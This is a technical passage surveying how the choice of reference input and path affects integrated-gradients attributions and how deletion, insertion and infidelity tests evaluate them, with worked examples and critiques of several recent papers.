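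Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject the near-zero rule. Their main example is DETR, a network that finds objects in a picture and outputs class scores and box coordinates for each one. DETR still produces boxes and class scores when given a completely black image, and finding an input that brings all these outputs to zero together would be almost impossible. They argue that the rule seemed workable only because classifiers usually end in a softmax, which turns logits into probabilities and pushes most of them close to zero. They propose choosing the reference based on the inputs alone, accepting whatever output it gives, and interpreting the scores as explaining how the difference between the two inputs accounts for the difference between their outputs.

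This interpretation follows from completeness, which holds for any reference, so Cui and Fan are right that the near-zero rule is not a requirement. The rule is still useful as a warning sign, as the medical example shows. Their own rule gives little guidance, since it allows any image as the reference. They favour an all-zero image because, they argue, zero is the starting point for pixel values for both people and models.

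Cui and Fan propose to judge attributions by their attribution error, which measures how far they fall short of completeness. On 1,194 images from the COCO dataset, the error for DETR's class logits was 0.50 with integrated gradients applied to features late in the network, and 15.85 with ODAM, which multiplies internal features by their gradients in a single step. They concede that the comparison is not strictly fair because the two methods have different references.

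Attribution error is a completeness check, so it cannot show whether the reference was sensible. Cui and Fan use the all-zero image in all their experiments, so they do not compare references.

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, recommend a neutral reference for two-class classifiers, at which the model gives each class a probability of one half. Of the neutral points that resemble the training data, the reference should be the one closest to the input. The scores then explain why the model predicted one class instead of giving both equal probability.

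They tested the idea on synthetic data. In a two-feature example, a neutral reference inside the data gave both features positive scores, while a reference outside the data gave one positive and one negative score. Simulated brain images showed the same contrast between their preferred reference and a random one. But the positive scores largely result from how they choose the reference. The shortest route from the boundary between the classes to the input starts in the direction of the gradient, so each feature first moves in the direction that raises the output. The signs are therefore weak evidence that the scores are more faithful. The signs also don't show whether a feature is above or below its reference value, so Morasso and colleagues recommend examining the average slope and the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ separately.

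### What common references assume about a missing pixel

Models rarely have an input value that means "unknown", so every reference has to put some real value in place of a missing feature. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares six ways of doing this for images:

- A constant colour treats a missing pixel as, say, black. Pixels of that colour score zero.
- The maximum-distance reference gives each pixel the valid value farthest from its present one. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.3 becomes 1 and a pixel at 0.7 becomes 0. No pixel can match its reference, but the result is a harsh negative of the photograph, which contains a great deal of information about it.
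- A blurred copy treats missing information as missing detail. In a smooth area such as a clear sky, blurring changes little, so the pixels there get low scores and the heat map favours edges and texture.
- Uniform noise treats a missing pixel as equally likely to have any valid value, regardless of its neighbours. Some pixels will match their reference by chance. For a grey pixel at 0.5, one draw in ten falls within 0.05 of it.
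- Gaussian noise adds random variation to the photograph itself, with a standard deviation σ that the user chooses. If σ is small, the object remains visible in the reference, which then hardly represents absence.
- Training data treats a missing pixel as having the values it has in other photographs. This preserves the relationships between neighbouring pixels, but any one training photograph contains objects of its own.

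Users of the noise and training-data references usually average the scores over many draws, which removes the effect of chance matches but requires more computation. The average of all training images is another option. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this average is a uniform grey picture. It is near the middle of the data but looks like none of the photographs, and pixels of that same grey get a score of zero, just as black pixels do with a black reference.

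The same paper adds that the straight line from a zero reference to the input starts outside the data distribution, where training does not constrain the gradients. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found the largest gradients near the reference, so when the reference is a black image, much of the heat map can come from gradients at very dark versions of the photograph.

The article also tested which reference best identifies the pixels that a network uses. It computed attributions for 1,000 photographs that Inception V4 had classified correctly, removed the highest-scoring pixels, and recorded how far the logit of the correct class fell. A larger fall counted in favour of the reference. One version of the test replaced the pixels with an average value, and another blurred them. A random ranking of pixels served as a control.

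Uniform noise and training data did better than most of the other references. The blurred reference did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them. This match may partly explain the result, since a reference that treats blur as absence should be good at finding pixels whose blurring lowers the output. The article raises the question of whether uniform noise would gain in the same way from a test that replaced pixels with uniform noise, but does not test this.

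A second test in the article removed a box from each image around the centre of mass of its heat map. All the references performed about equally and only slightly better than random noise, perhaps because most photographs have their subject in the middle.

The article acknowledges several limits to this comparison. It used 500 samples for every reference, although references that involve random draws need more samples to converge than a constant colour does. The comparison included only one amount of blur and one amount of Gaussian noise, and the article describes both choices as somewhat arbitrary. The altered photographs may also be out-of-distribution. The article does not name a best reference, and its results don't support choosing one.

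### Two networks that differ only by a shift

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, constructed two networks that make identical predictions from differently coded data. The first classifies handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white. The second receives the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so its values run from −1 to 0. The networks have the same weights and differ only in the constants, or biases, of the first layer. If a unit in that layer computes w·x + b in the first network, and the shift adds m to every image, the second network uses the bias b − w·m:

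w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b.

Everything after this point is the same in both networks, so each pair of matching images gives the same outputs and gradients. Both networks are 98.3% accurate.

The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical heat maps for the two networks, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with an all-zero reference gave different ones. For example, in a linear model with a slope of 3, a white pixel has the value 1 in the first coding and scores 3 · (1 − 0) = 3. In the second coding, the same pixel has the value 0 and scores 3 · (0 − 0) = 0. The scores differ because the reference value 0 means black in the first coding and white in the second. When Kindermans and colleagues used the lowest pixel value in each dataset as the reference, which is black in both codings, the heat maps matched.

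They then designed shifts that changed the heat maps even with this black reference. One shift added a picture of a checkered box to every image, and the box appeared in the heat maps. Another used a hand-drawn cat. They calculated the shift that would make gradient times input reproduce the cat for one particular digit, and limited it to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible. Integrated gradients also showed the cat, with either the zero or the black reference. PatternAttribution, which derives its reference from how the data vary, was unaffected.

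Kindermans and colleagues conclude that these methods are unreliable. They propose a requirement called input invariance, under which an attribution should respond to a transformation of the input only as the model itself does. But integrated gradients depends on three things: the network, the input and the reference. The experiment adjusted the first two for the shift but did not always adjust the third. If the reference moves as well,

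(x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′,

and the gradients at matching points along the two lines are equal. The scores are then the same for any shift, including the cat. Affine scale invariance, the axiom that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use, likewise changes the units of the input and the reference together.

The problem therefore lies in rules that ignore what the pixel values represent, such as "use all zeros" or "use the lowest pixel value in the dataset", and not in the formula. After the cat shift, an empty image is no longer a constant colour, because the cat has been added to it. Taking the lowest value in the dataset separately for each pixel would have moved the reference by exactly the right amount.

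The criticism is fair for gradient times input, which always compares the input with zero and doesn't let the user choose another reference. It also applies to anyone who uses zeros by default without checking how the data were prepared. If the network receives images with the average pixel value subtracted, a reference of zeros is grey, not black. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data could undo the shifts they tried, but not every possible transformation. They also worry that such mistakes would be harder to notice in sound or text, where they wouldn't show up as a recognisable image, such as a cat.

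### How much the choice matters in practice

Morasso and colleagues list earlier studies in neuroimaging, geoscience, credit-card data and image classification, all of which found that different references led to different attributions. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measures how the reference affects test results. It proposes a new path from the reference to the input and compares it with two older methods on 500 ImageNet photographs, using the classifier ResNet18. Its measure, DiffID, is the insertion test result minus the deletion test result, so higher is better.

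| Method | Zero reference | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Integrated gradients scored almost twice as high with a blurred reference as with zeros. Spectral integrated gradients ranked first with the zero and blurred references, but guided integrated gradients ranked first with the mean colour. With the blurred reference, ordinary integrated gradients overtook the guided version. Comparing the methods using only the zero reference would therefore understate how well integrated gradients can score. The paper evaluates its own method, and its measure depends on the replacement values used in the tests, so the exact numbers deserve less weight than the changes in ranking.

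Blur does not help every method. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tried twelve references with its own variant of integrated gradients. Replacing zeros with blur worsened the deletion score, where lower is better, by about 5% on one network (from 0.537 to 0.564) and 3% on another (from 0.327 to 0.337). The paper concludes that the effects of the reference depend on the network and follow no systematic pattern.

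Some fields have a more natural reference than zeros. *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics by Bardhan and colleagues, who averaged over background events and got more meaningful attributions than with a zero reference. Background events are ordinary collisions that lack the signal physicists are looking for. They suit the physicists' question, which is already about what distinguishes a signal from the background.

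Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, report much less dependence on the reference. They trained five networks, each on a different subset of participants, to distinguish 70 people with depression from 70 healthy people by their electroencephalograms (EEGs), which recorded the brain's electrical activity through 19 channels on the scalp. They computed integrated gradients with a reference of zeros and with one of Gaussian noise that had the mean and variance of the training data, then compared the two resulting rankings of the channels. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, was "consistently high" across the five networks.

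This agreement may not hold more generally. Šarčević and Frid rescaled each channel to a mean of zero, so both references were centred on the same average signal. They also averaged the absolute scores over time, recordings and people before ranking the channels, which could hide large differences in individual attributions. Finally, they describe the second reference as specific to each subject in their results section, but as noise based on the training data in their methods section, so it is unclear which comparison produced the agreement.

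## Ways to choose the reference and the path

Integrated gradients lets the user choose the reference and the path from it to the input. By default, the reference is a black image and the path is a straight line. Some researchers use many references instead of one, or choose a reference by the prediction it produces. Others keep the reference but use a path that isn't straight, or change how credit is assigned for each step along the path.

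### Averaging over many references

Expected gradients, a method by Erion, Janizek and colleagues, uses a reference distribution, usually the training data, and averages integrated gradients over it:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))].

The average E runs over references x′ drawn from the distribution and positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each sample uses one random reference, one random point on the line from that reference to the input, and the gradient at that point.

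In the earlier example, f = x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), suppose the references (0, 0) and (2, 0) are equally likely. Integrated gradients gives 3 and 3 for the first reference and 0 and 6 for the second, so expected gradients, which averages these scores, gives 1.5 and 4.5. The scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the references, here 6 − 0. A feature no longer scores zero just because it matches one reference. But averaging can also hide a pixel's effect, since a pixel that scores 2 against one reference and −2 against another equally likely one gets 0.

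Random sampling converges more slowly because the typical error of the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. In this example, single samples for x₁ have a standard deviation of about 1.9, so reaching a typical error of 1% takes roughly 17,000 gradients. The evenly spaced sum for integrated gradients, with the single reference (0, 0), comes within 1% after 100 gradients.

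If the references are noisy copies of the input, x′ = x + ε, expected gradients resembles SmoothGrad because both average slopes at noisy copies of the input. But SmoothGrad weights every slope equally, while expected gradients multiplies each one by −εᵢ, which is positive as often as it is negative. In a linear model, SmoothGrad returns the weights and expected gradients returns zeros. For f(x) = x², SmoothGrad gives the slope 2x, while expected gradients measures the function's curvature and gives −σ² at every x, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

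Local path integration, which Peiyu Yang and colleagues proposed in 2023, also draws its references from near the input. Nearby references keep the path among realistic inputs, but they usually still contain the object, so they represent its absence poorly. They can also reintroduce the saturation problem. For example, in the network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, every reference above 1 gives a score of 0.

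### References with a neutral prediction

A black image may mean nothing to a person and a great deal to a network that sorts black images from white ones. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, therefore picks the reference by the network's own output. The reference is the input whose predicted probabilities p₁ to p_C have the highest entropy,

H = −Σ p_c · log p_c,

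which is greatest when all C classes are equally likely. Gradient ascent on the input finds it, and one search per network serves every prediction.

Tan first tested the idea on artificial tables of 10,000 rows in which only some columns determined the label. A small network learned each table perfectly. Tan then tried every constant value in the valid range as the reference and compared the scores with an ideal attribution of 1 for the relevant columns and 0 for the others. The scores came closest to this ideal when the reference was near the value with the highest entropy.

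Handwritten digits have no ideal attribution, so Tan combined the heat maps of several methods into a substitute. On two networks, the best constant reference for 100 test images nearly matched the entropy peak, which was near zero. On two others, where the peak was away from zero, the best references shifted in the same direction, though less neatly. This is weaker evidence than the tables provide, because attribution methods can agree and still be wrong. Tan's proposed deletion test has a similar weakness, because it uses the maximum-entropy reference as its replacement value and so could favour attributions computed from that reference.

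An equal split between classes is also an odd choice of neutral prediction when some classes are much more common than others. If 99% of patients are healthy, a predicted 50% chance of illness is alarming. *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) defines the neutral prediction f₀ as the best constant guess without any information about the case. For a model that predicts a quantity, this is the average outcome, and for a classifier, it is the class frequencies.

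Many inputs usually produce the neutral prediction, and Hentschel averages over the realistic ones:

CIG(x) = E[IG(x; X₀) | f(X₀) = f₀].

Here IG(x; X₀) is the integrated-gradients attribution with reference X₀, and X₀ follows the data distribution restricted to neutral inputs. Because few observations have a prediction of exactly f₀, the method weights each observed input by how close its prediction is to f₀, then adjusts the weights as little as possible so that the weighted average prediction equals f₀. The scores add up to f(x) − f₀. For classifiers, Hentschel applies the method to logits, shifted to average zero across the classes.

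The average input is not a substitute, because its output can differ from the average output. If f(x) = x² and x takes the values −2, 0 and 2 equally often, the average input is 0 and its output is 0, but the average output is 8/3. Scores computed from the average input therefore add up to the wrong total. Expected gradients over the whole dataset gives the right total if the model's average prediction equals f₀, although it may divide that total differently. Hentschel calls these differences biases, but the word fits only if the user wants to know why the prediction differs from the neutral one. The other references suit other questions. Near-neutral references also have a more general advantage in precision. In Hentschel's examples, their attributions vary less than those from references drawn from all the data, so fewer draws are needed for the same accuracy.

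An auditor or regulator may want to see a single reference rather than a weighted set. For this case, Hentschel suggests the neutral input closest to the average of the data, but warns that it may not resemble any real observation. Morasso and colleagues instead choose the neutral input closest to the input being explained.

An input can contain strong evidence and still produce a neutral prediction. A loan applicant with a very high income and very high debts, for example, may get an average score because the two cancel out. Hentschel's reference distribution includes such applicants, and a maximum-entropy search can also end at an input full of conflicting evidence.

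### A reference in the space of predictions

*FRInGe* takes the neutral prediction as its target and lets the image follow. It works in four steps:

1. Take the square roots of the predicted probabilities. Their squares sum to 1, so the prediction becomes a point on a sphere, and the prediction that gives every class equal probability becomes another.
2. Place waypoints at equal distances along the shortest arc between the two points. For a two-class prediction of 0.9 and 0.1, the halfway waypoint is 0.72 and 0.28.
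3. Starting from the photograph, change the pixels little by little so that the prediction approaches each waypoint in turn. Two limits apply to every step, one on the estimated change in the prediction and one on the change in the pixels.
4. Add up the slopes of the class's logit along the resulting route, each multiplied by the pixel's movement.

The target need not be uniform. A tie between two chosen classes would explain why the network preferred one to the other.

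Completeness holds relative to the image that the procedure reaches, and the network's prediction for that image may fall short of the target. The object may also still be visible in the image, because small changes to a photograph can be enough to confuse a classifier. On six ImageNet networks, FRInGe improved most clearly on Magnitude Aligned Scoring, a test that depends on the size of the attribution scores as well as their order. The paper claims only that FRInGe is competitive on ordinary deletion and insertion measures.

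### Should removed features depend on the ones that stay?

Computing Shapley values involves removing some features while keeping others, which adds a further choice about the reference. Values for the removed features can be drawn independently of the kept features, or conditionally, from cases where the kept features have the same values as in the input being explained.

Hentschel recounts the dispute over whether to draw features independently or conditionally. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a family of Shapley methods, with conditional averages in 2017, but practical versions often drew features independently. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum defended independent draws in 2020, arguing that an explanation should describe the model and not the correlations in its data. Aas, Jullum and Løland, and separately Frye and colleagues, defended conditional draws in 2021 because independent draws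 produce combinations of features that never occur. Chen, Janizek and colleagues described the choice as being "true to the model" or "true to the data".

A small example shows what is at stake. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and are both 0 or both 1 equally often. The models f = x₁ and g = 11x₁ − 10x₂ then agree on every input that ever occurs. At (1, 1), their Shapley values are:

| Model | Independent: x₁, x₂ | Conditional: x₁, x₂ |
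|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| g = 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 5.5, −5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Conditional removal gives half the credit for f's output to x₂, even though f does not use it. Independent removal gives very different scores to two models that agree on every real case. Someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden variable needs independent removal, while someone who wants to know which measurements contain the information behind a prediction may prefer conditional removal.

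Expected gradients is true to the model here, even when its references are real data. For g, it gives attributions of 5.5 and −5. The references (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both realistic, and so is the line between them, along which x₁ and x₂ stay equal. But the slope for x₁ still measures how g would change if x₁ moved alone. Realistic references and paths are therefore not enough to make a gradient-based attribution true to the data.

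Conditional removal is also hard to carry out, since it requires the distribution of the missing features given any set of kept ones. Hentschel's method avoids this by conditioning only on the prediction. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) applies the same idea to Shapley values. Users of Shapley values often choose a background distribution for convenience, such as the whole training sample, a random part of it or a few cluster centres.

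### Why the straight line collects noise

A path method can follow any route γ(t) from the reference, at t = 0, to the input, at t = 1. Feature i gets the score

∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) · γ′ᵢ(t) dt,

where γ′ᵢ(t) is the speed at which the feature is moving. The chain rule again makes the scores add up to the difference in output, but the route decides who gets what. For x₁·x₂ from (0, 0) to (2, 3), moving x₁ first gives scores of 0 and 6, moving x₂ first gives 6 and 0, and the straight line gives 3 and 3.

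Completeness does not rule out noise. Where the output is flat, the contributions of all features must cancel at each step, but individual contributions can still be large and accumulate in the heat map. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* traces this noise to the straight-line path, which introduces broad shapes and fine texture at the same rate. Because networks respond erratically to fine texture, the path collects erratic gradients from the start, before the image contains anything recognisable.

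### Guided and Blur Integrated Gradients

*Guided Integrated Gradients* lets the network's slopes choose the route. Starting at the reference, it repeats these steps:

1. Compute the slope for every feature at the current point.
2. Among the features that have not yet reached their input values, select those with the smallest absolute slopes, for example the lowest 10%.
3. Move the selected features towards their input values, and add slope times movement to their scores.

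Guided IG moves features with steep slopes later, so the path tends to avoid regions where the output changes sharply. This can hide a feature's effect, as it does for the function x₁·x₂ with reference (0, 1) and input (2, 3). The slopes at the reference are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Guided IG moves one feature at a time, so it takes x₂ from 1 to 3 while the slope for x₂ is 0, and then takes x₁ from 0 to 2 at a slope of 3. The scores for x₁ and x₂ are 6 and 0, compared with 4 and 2 on the straight line. But x₂ matters at the input, since returning it to 1 would lower the output from 6 to 2. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* argues more generally that avoiding steep regions discards useful signal along with the noise.

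Guided IG keeps completeness, and a feature that has no effect on the model's output still scores zero. It loses linearity because the path depends on the model. Adding 5x₂ to the model above makes x₁ the feature with the smaller slope, so x₁ now moves first and the scores become 2 and 14. Attributing the original model and 5x₂ separately and then adding the scores gives 6 and 10 instead.

Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the input and sharpens it in small steps, multiplying each pixel's gradient by the change in its value. This path is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the model, so Blur IG satisfies linearity. The scores add up to the difference in output between the sharp image and the blurred one. The Spectral IG paper observes that Blur IG tends to highlight outlines, which is consistent with the earlier point that blurring hardly changes smooth areas.

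### Spectral Integrated Gradients

Spectral IG also goes from coarse to fine, but can start from any reference. It treats the difference between input and reference as a grid of numbers, one grid per colour channel. Singular value decomposition splits the grid into simple patterns, each with a size σ. For natural images, the large patterns mostly hold broad structure and the small ones texture and noise. The path adds the patterns in order of size. Pattern i begins to enter at

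sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

and is complete at sᵢ + ω, where σ₁ is the largest size. The overlap ω is 0.4 by default. With ω = 1, all the patterns enter together and the path is the straight line.

Consider a grid of four pixels that differ from the reference by 2 and 2 in the top row and 2 and −1 in the bottom row. It is the sum of two patterns, of sizes 3 and 2:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
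|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pattern | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Smaller pattern | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

The path adds the larger pattern between t = 0 and 0.4 and the smaller one between t = 0.2 and 0.6. The top-left pixel rises to 2.2 and then falls to 2, while the top-right pixel rises steadily to 2.

Spectral IG can therefore violate the symmetry axiom. Suppose the reference is all zeros and the model multiplies the two top pixels, giving an output of 4. Swapping the pixels never changes the output, and they have equal values at both ends of the path, so the axiom requires scores of 2 and 2. Spectral IG gives 1.1 and 2.9. The paper proves a different kind of symmetry, in which the heat map rotates or reflects with the image if those changes don't affect the classifier's output. Spectral IG also keeps completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and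 zero scores for ignored features, but the paper's claim that it preserves all the axiomatic guarantees of integrated gradients is too strong.

Adding patterns in order of size gives the closest possible approximation to the image at each level of complexity, but the paper acknowledges that this does not make the scores faithful. The link between size and meaning is also specific to images. In a pilot study on text, Spectral IG came close to ordinary integrated gradients only when ω was large.

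### Changing the weights instead of the route

Entropy-Regularized IG (ERIG) usually stays on the straight line. At each of 200 steps it measures the change in the output, then divides that change among the features with the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

where gᵢ is the slope for feature i and τ is a temperature, set to 3. A high temperature makes the weights nearly equal. The weights always sum to 1, so completeness holds.

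Other properties no longer hold. A feature with no effect on the output can receive credit, because a slope of 0 still puts exp(0) = 1 in the numerator of its weight. The model f = x₁ doesn't depend on x₂, so the slopes are 1 and 0, but the weights are 0.58 and 0.42, and x₂ receives 42% of the credit when x₁ rises from 0 to 1. IDGI, an earlier method that uses weights proportional to gᵢ², would give x₂ no credit.

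Squaring the slopes also discards their signs. For f = x₁ − x₂ at (2, 1) with reference (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. ERIG attributes 0.5 to each, although x₂ lowers the output. In the paper's experiments, restoring the signs improved the heat maps' overlap with the objects but lowered the insertion scores by 0.04 to 0.30 on all six ImageNet networks.

The methods compare as follows on three of the axioms:

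| Method | Scores add up to the output at the input minus | Ignored feature scores zero | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | the average output over the references | yes | yes |
| Canonical IG | the neutral prediction | yes | no, the references depend on the model |
| FRInGe | the output at the image reached | yes | no |
| Guided IG | the output at the reference | yes | no |
| Blur IG | the output at the blurred copy | yes | yes |
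| Spectral IG | the output at the reference | yes | yes |
| ERIG | the output at the reference | no | no |

### Does the path or the reference make the difference?

The Spectral IG paper compares paths mainly by DiffID, the insertion result minus the deletion result. The insertion test reveals pixels in order of their scores, and the deletion test removes them in the same order. Each result is the average class probability over the test, so it reflects how quickly the probability rises during insertion or falls during deletion. The subtraction is meant to cancel distortions that altered images cause in both tests, though it may not do so.

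On ImageNet photographs with the network ResNet18, Spectral IG had a DiffID score of 0.342, Guided IG 0.251 and ordinary integrated gradients 0.159, all with a zero reference. Blur IG, which starts from a blurred copy of the photograph, scored 0.312. Across nine combinations of three datasets and three networks, Spectral IG scored highest in seven, and Guided IG did worse than the straight path of ordinary integrated gradients in three.

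Blur IG's score therefore reflects a change of both reference and path. In the paper's separate test of references, a straight-line path from a blurred copy scored 0.304, close to Blur IG's 0.312, which suggests that most of Blur IG's advantage came from its reference. This comparison is only rough because the amounts of blur may have differed.

The same test shows how much each path gains over the straight line once both use the same reference:

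| Reference | Guided IG minus IG | Spectral IG minus IG |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | +0.098 | +0.189 |
| Mean colour | +0.060 | +0.053 |
| Blurred copy | −0.015 | +0.010 |

With a blurred reference, a better path has almost no advantage. Spectral IG depends less on the choice of reference than the other methods do. Its scores varied by 0.032 across the three references, compared with 0.078 for Guided IG and 0.147 for ordinary integrated gradients. However, it is sensitive to its own setting, ω. On photographs of pets, raising ω from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered its DiffID from 0.521 to 0.363, below the 0.379 of the straight-line path.

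Two other methods in the comparison, Enhanced IG and Manifold IG, keep the path close to realistic images by moving through the internal space of a generative model. On ImageNet with ResNet18 they scored 0.150 and 0.160, no better than the straight line. This counts against the idea that unrealistic images along the path are the main problem, although the result might differ with a better generative model. Both methods' attributions depend on the generative model as well as the classifier.

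In all of these comparisons, researchers tested their own method against rivals they ran themselves. DiffID is also built from a single family of tests. The Spectral IG paper adds retraining and localisation tests, and its method did well on those too.

ERIG's results show why one family of tests is not enough. On insertion, deletion and a related ranking test, ERIG beat the strongest competing method by an average of only 0.44% across six ImageNet networks, but its gains in stability and in overlap with the object were large. Some of the stability may come from the design, since nearly equal weights limit how much the scores can change.

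ERIG's dependence on the reference also looks different from one measure to another. Here are six of the twelve references tested in the paper, with the insertion score and the overlap between the heat map and the object's outline (their shared area divided by their combined area). Higher is better for both.

| Reference | EVA-02: insertion | EVA-02: overlap | ResNet101: insertion | ResNet101: overlap |
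|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.591 | 0.132 | 0.489 | 0.162 |
| Ones | 0.587 | 0.121 | 0.492 | 0.157 |
| Uniform noise | 0.618 | 0.091 | 0.455 | 0.166 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.612 | 0.032 | 0.457 | 0.158 |
| Blurred copy | 0.580 | 0.097 | 0.478 | 0.154 |
| Shuffled windows | 0.549 | 0.027 | 0.425 | 0.137 |

Constant colours mostly behaved like zeros, but choosing a random colour for each image made ERIG's attributions on ResNet101 more than a hundred times as sensitive to small changes in the input. Gaussian noise cut the overlap on EVA-02 by three quarters but hardly changed it on ResNet101. It also raised the insertion score on EVA-02, so on that model noise was a worse reference than zeros by overlap and a better one by insertion score. The paper varied the reference only for ERIG, its own method, so these results don't show whether ERIG depends on the reference more or less than the methods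 it was compared with.

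## Deletion and insertion tests

Most comparisons of references and paths rely on deletion and insertion scores. Both tests replace features with other values and record the network's output, so the tester must choose a replacement value for removed features. This choice resembles the choice of a reference input, but the replacement value is part of the test and can differ from the reference.

### How the tests work

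The deletion test takes one input and one attribution and proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Put the replacement value in place of the top feature, run the network and record the output.
3. Replace the second feature as well, record the output again, and continue until no original feature is left.
4. Plot the outputs against the number of replaced features and take the area under the curve.

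With d features, the area is the average

(1/d) · Σₖ F(x⁽ᵏ⁾),

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input with its k highest-scoring features replaced. A small area counts in favour of the attribution, because the output fell early. The insertion test starts with an input made up entirely of replacement values and restores the original features, highest score first. Here a large area is better.

An early version of the deletion test appeared in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), which replaced 9-by-9-pixel squares of photographs with random colours. The paper counted a region as relevant if replacing its information in arbitrary ways lowered the class score, so it avoided more specialised ways of removing information. *RISE* (2018) proposed deletion and insertion as a pair and argued that they are better than human judgement at finding what caused a prediction.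 Many papers, including *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), call the deletion test "pixel flipping".

If both tests use the same replacement values, insertion passes through the same inputs as a test that removes the lowest-scoring features first, only in reverse. Deletion therefore rewards finding features that the output depends on, and insertion rewards finding features that are enough to produce it. These can call for different rankings. Take

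f = 1.5 · max(x₁, x₂) + x₃

at (1, 1, 1), with 0 as the replacement value. The best deletion order starts with x₃ and gives outputs of 2.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Starting with x₁ is worse, because x₂ can stand in for it and the output stays at 2.5. The best insertion order starts with x₁, which brings the output to 1.5 at once, while x₃ would bring it only to 1.

The two tests also disagree on real networks. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports these scores on ImageNet photographs:

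| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| XRAI | 0.40 | 0.086 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.033 |
| ε-LRP | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.029 |

XRAI, which uses integrated gradients to score whole regions, ranks second of the six methods on insertion and last on deletion. RISE scores each pixel by the network's average output over randomly masked copies of the image that keep that pixel, and its maps are also smooth. A likely reason for the pattern is that restoring a connected region soon produces a recognisable object, while deleting scattered pixels quickly damages the whole picture.

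### How the replacement value decides the winner

The linear model F(x) = x₁ + 3x₂ at (5, 1) has an output of 8. Its two features can be ranked in only two ways, and the better ranking depends on the replacement values:

| Replacement values | Ranked first | Deletion outputs | Sum | Insertion outputs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | x₁ | 8, 3, 0 | 11 | 0, 5, 8 | 13 |
| (0, 0) | x₂ | 8, 5, 0 | 13 | 0, 3, 8 | 11 |
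| (4, −1) | x₁ | 8, 7, 1 | 16 | 1, 2, 8 | 11 |
| (4, −1) | x₂ | 8, 2, 1 | 11 | 1, 7, 8 | 16 |

With zeros, ranking x₁ first wins both tests. With (4, −1), ranking x₂ first wins both.

In a linear model, replacing feature i with the value rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ · (xᵢ − rᵢ). This is the score that integrated gradients gives feature i when r is the reference. The best ranking therefore comes from integrated gradients with the test's replacement values as the reference. Integrated gradients with a different reference can do worse on the test, even though its scores correctly attribute the difference in output between the input and that reference.

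Although networks are not linear, the same advantage may have helped blurred references in the earlier test that removed pixels by blurring them. A fair comparison of two references would need replacement values that match neither, or a separate test for each.

### Infidelity, a test of the scores' sizes

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores. In the linear example with zeros as replacement values, the attributions (5, 3) and (50, 30) get identical results, although the second overstates every effect tenfold. Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure, infidelity, that takes the sizes into account:

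INFD = E[(Σᵢ Iᵢ · Φᵢ − (F(x) − F(x − I)))²].

I is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution the tester chooses, and Φᵢ is the score of feature i. The sum is the drop in output predicted from the scores, and F(x) − F(x − I) is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared error of the prediction, so lower is better.

In this form, the scores are slopes, and the formula multiplies each by the size of the change in its feature. For contribution scores, the predicted drop is the sum of the scores of the replaced features. Suppose the test sets one of the two features to 0, choosing each with probability one half. The attribution (5, 3) predicts both drops exactly and has an infidelity of 0, while (50, 30) has an infidelity of (45² + 27²)/2 = 1,377.

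Infidelity still depends on the replacement values. With replacement values (4, −1), the actual drops are 1 and 6, and the infidelity of (5, 3) rises to 12.5. The slopes (1, 3) avoid this problem in a linear model because multiplying them by the change in the inputs always gives the actual drop. In a nonlinear network, no single list of slopes gives the actual drop for every change. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, a change to 0 requires a slope of 1/2, and a change to 1 requires a slope of 0.

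For any chosen distribution of changes, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares fit:

Φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ · E[I · (F(x) − F(x − I))].

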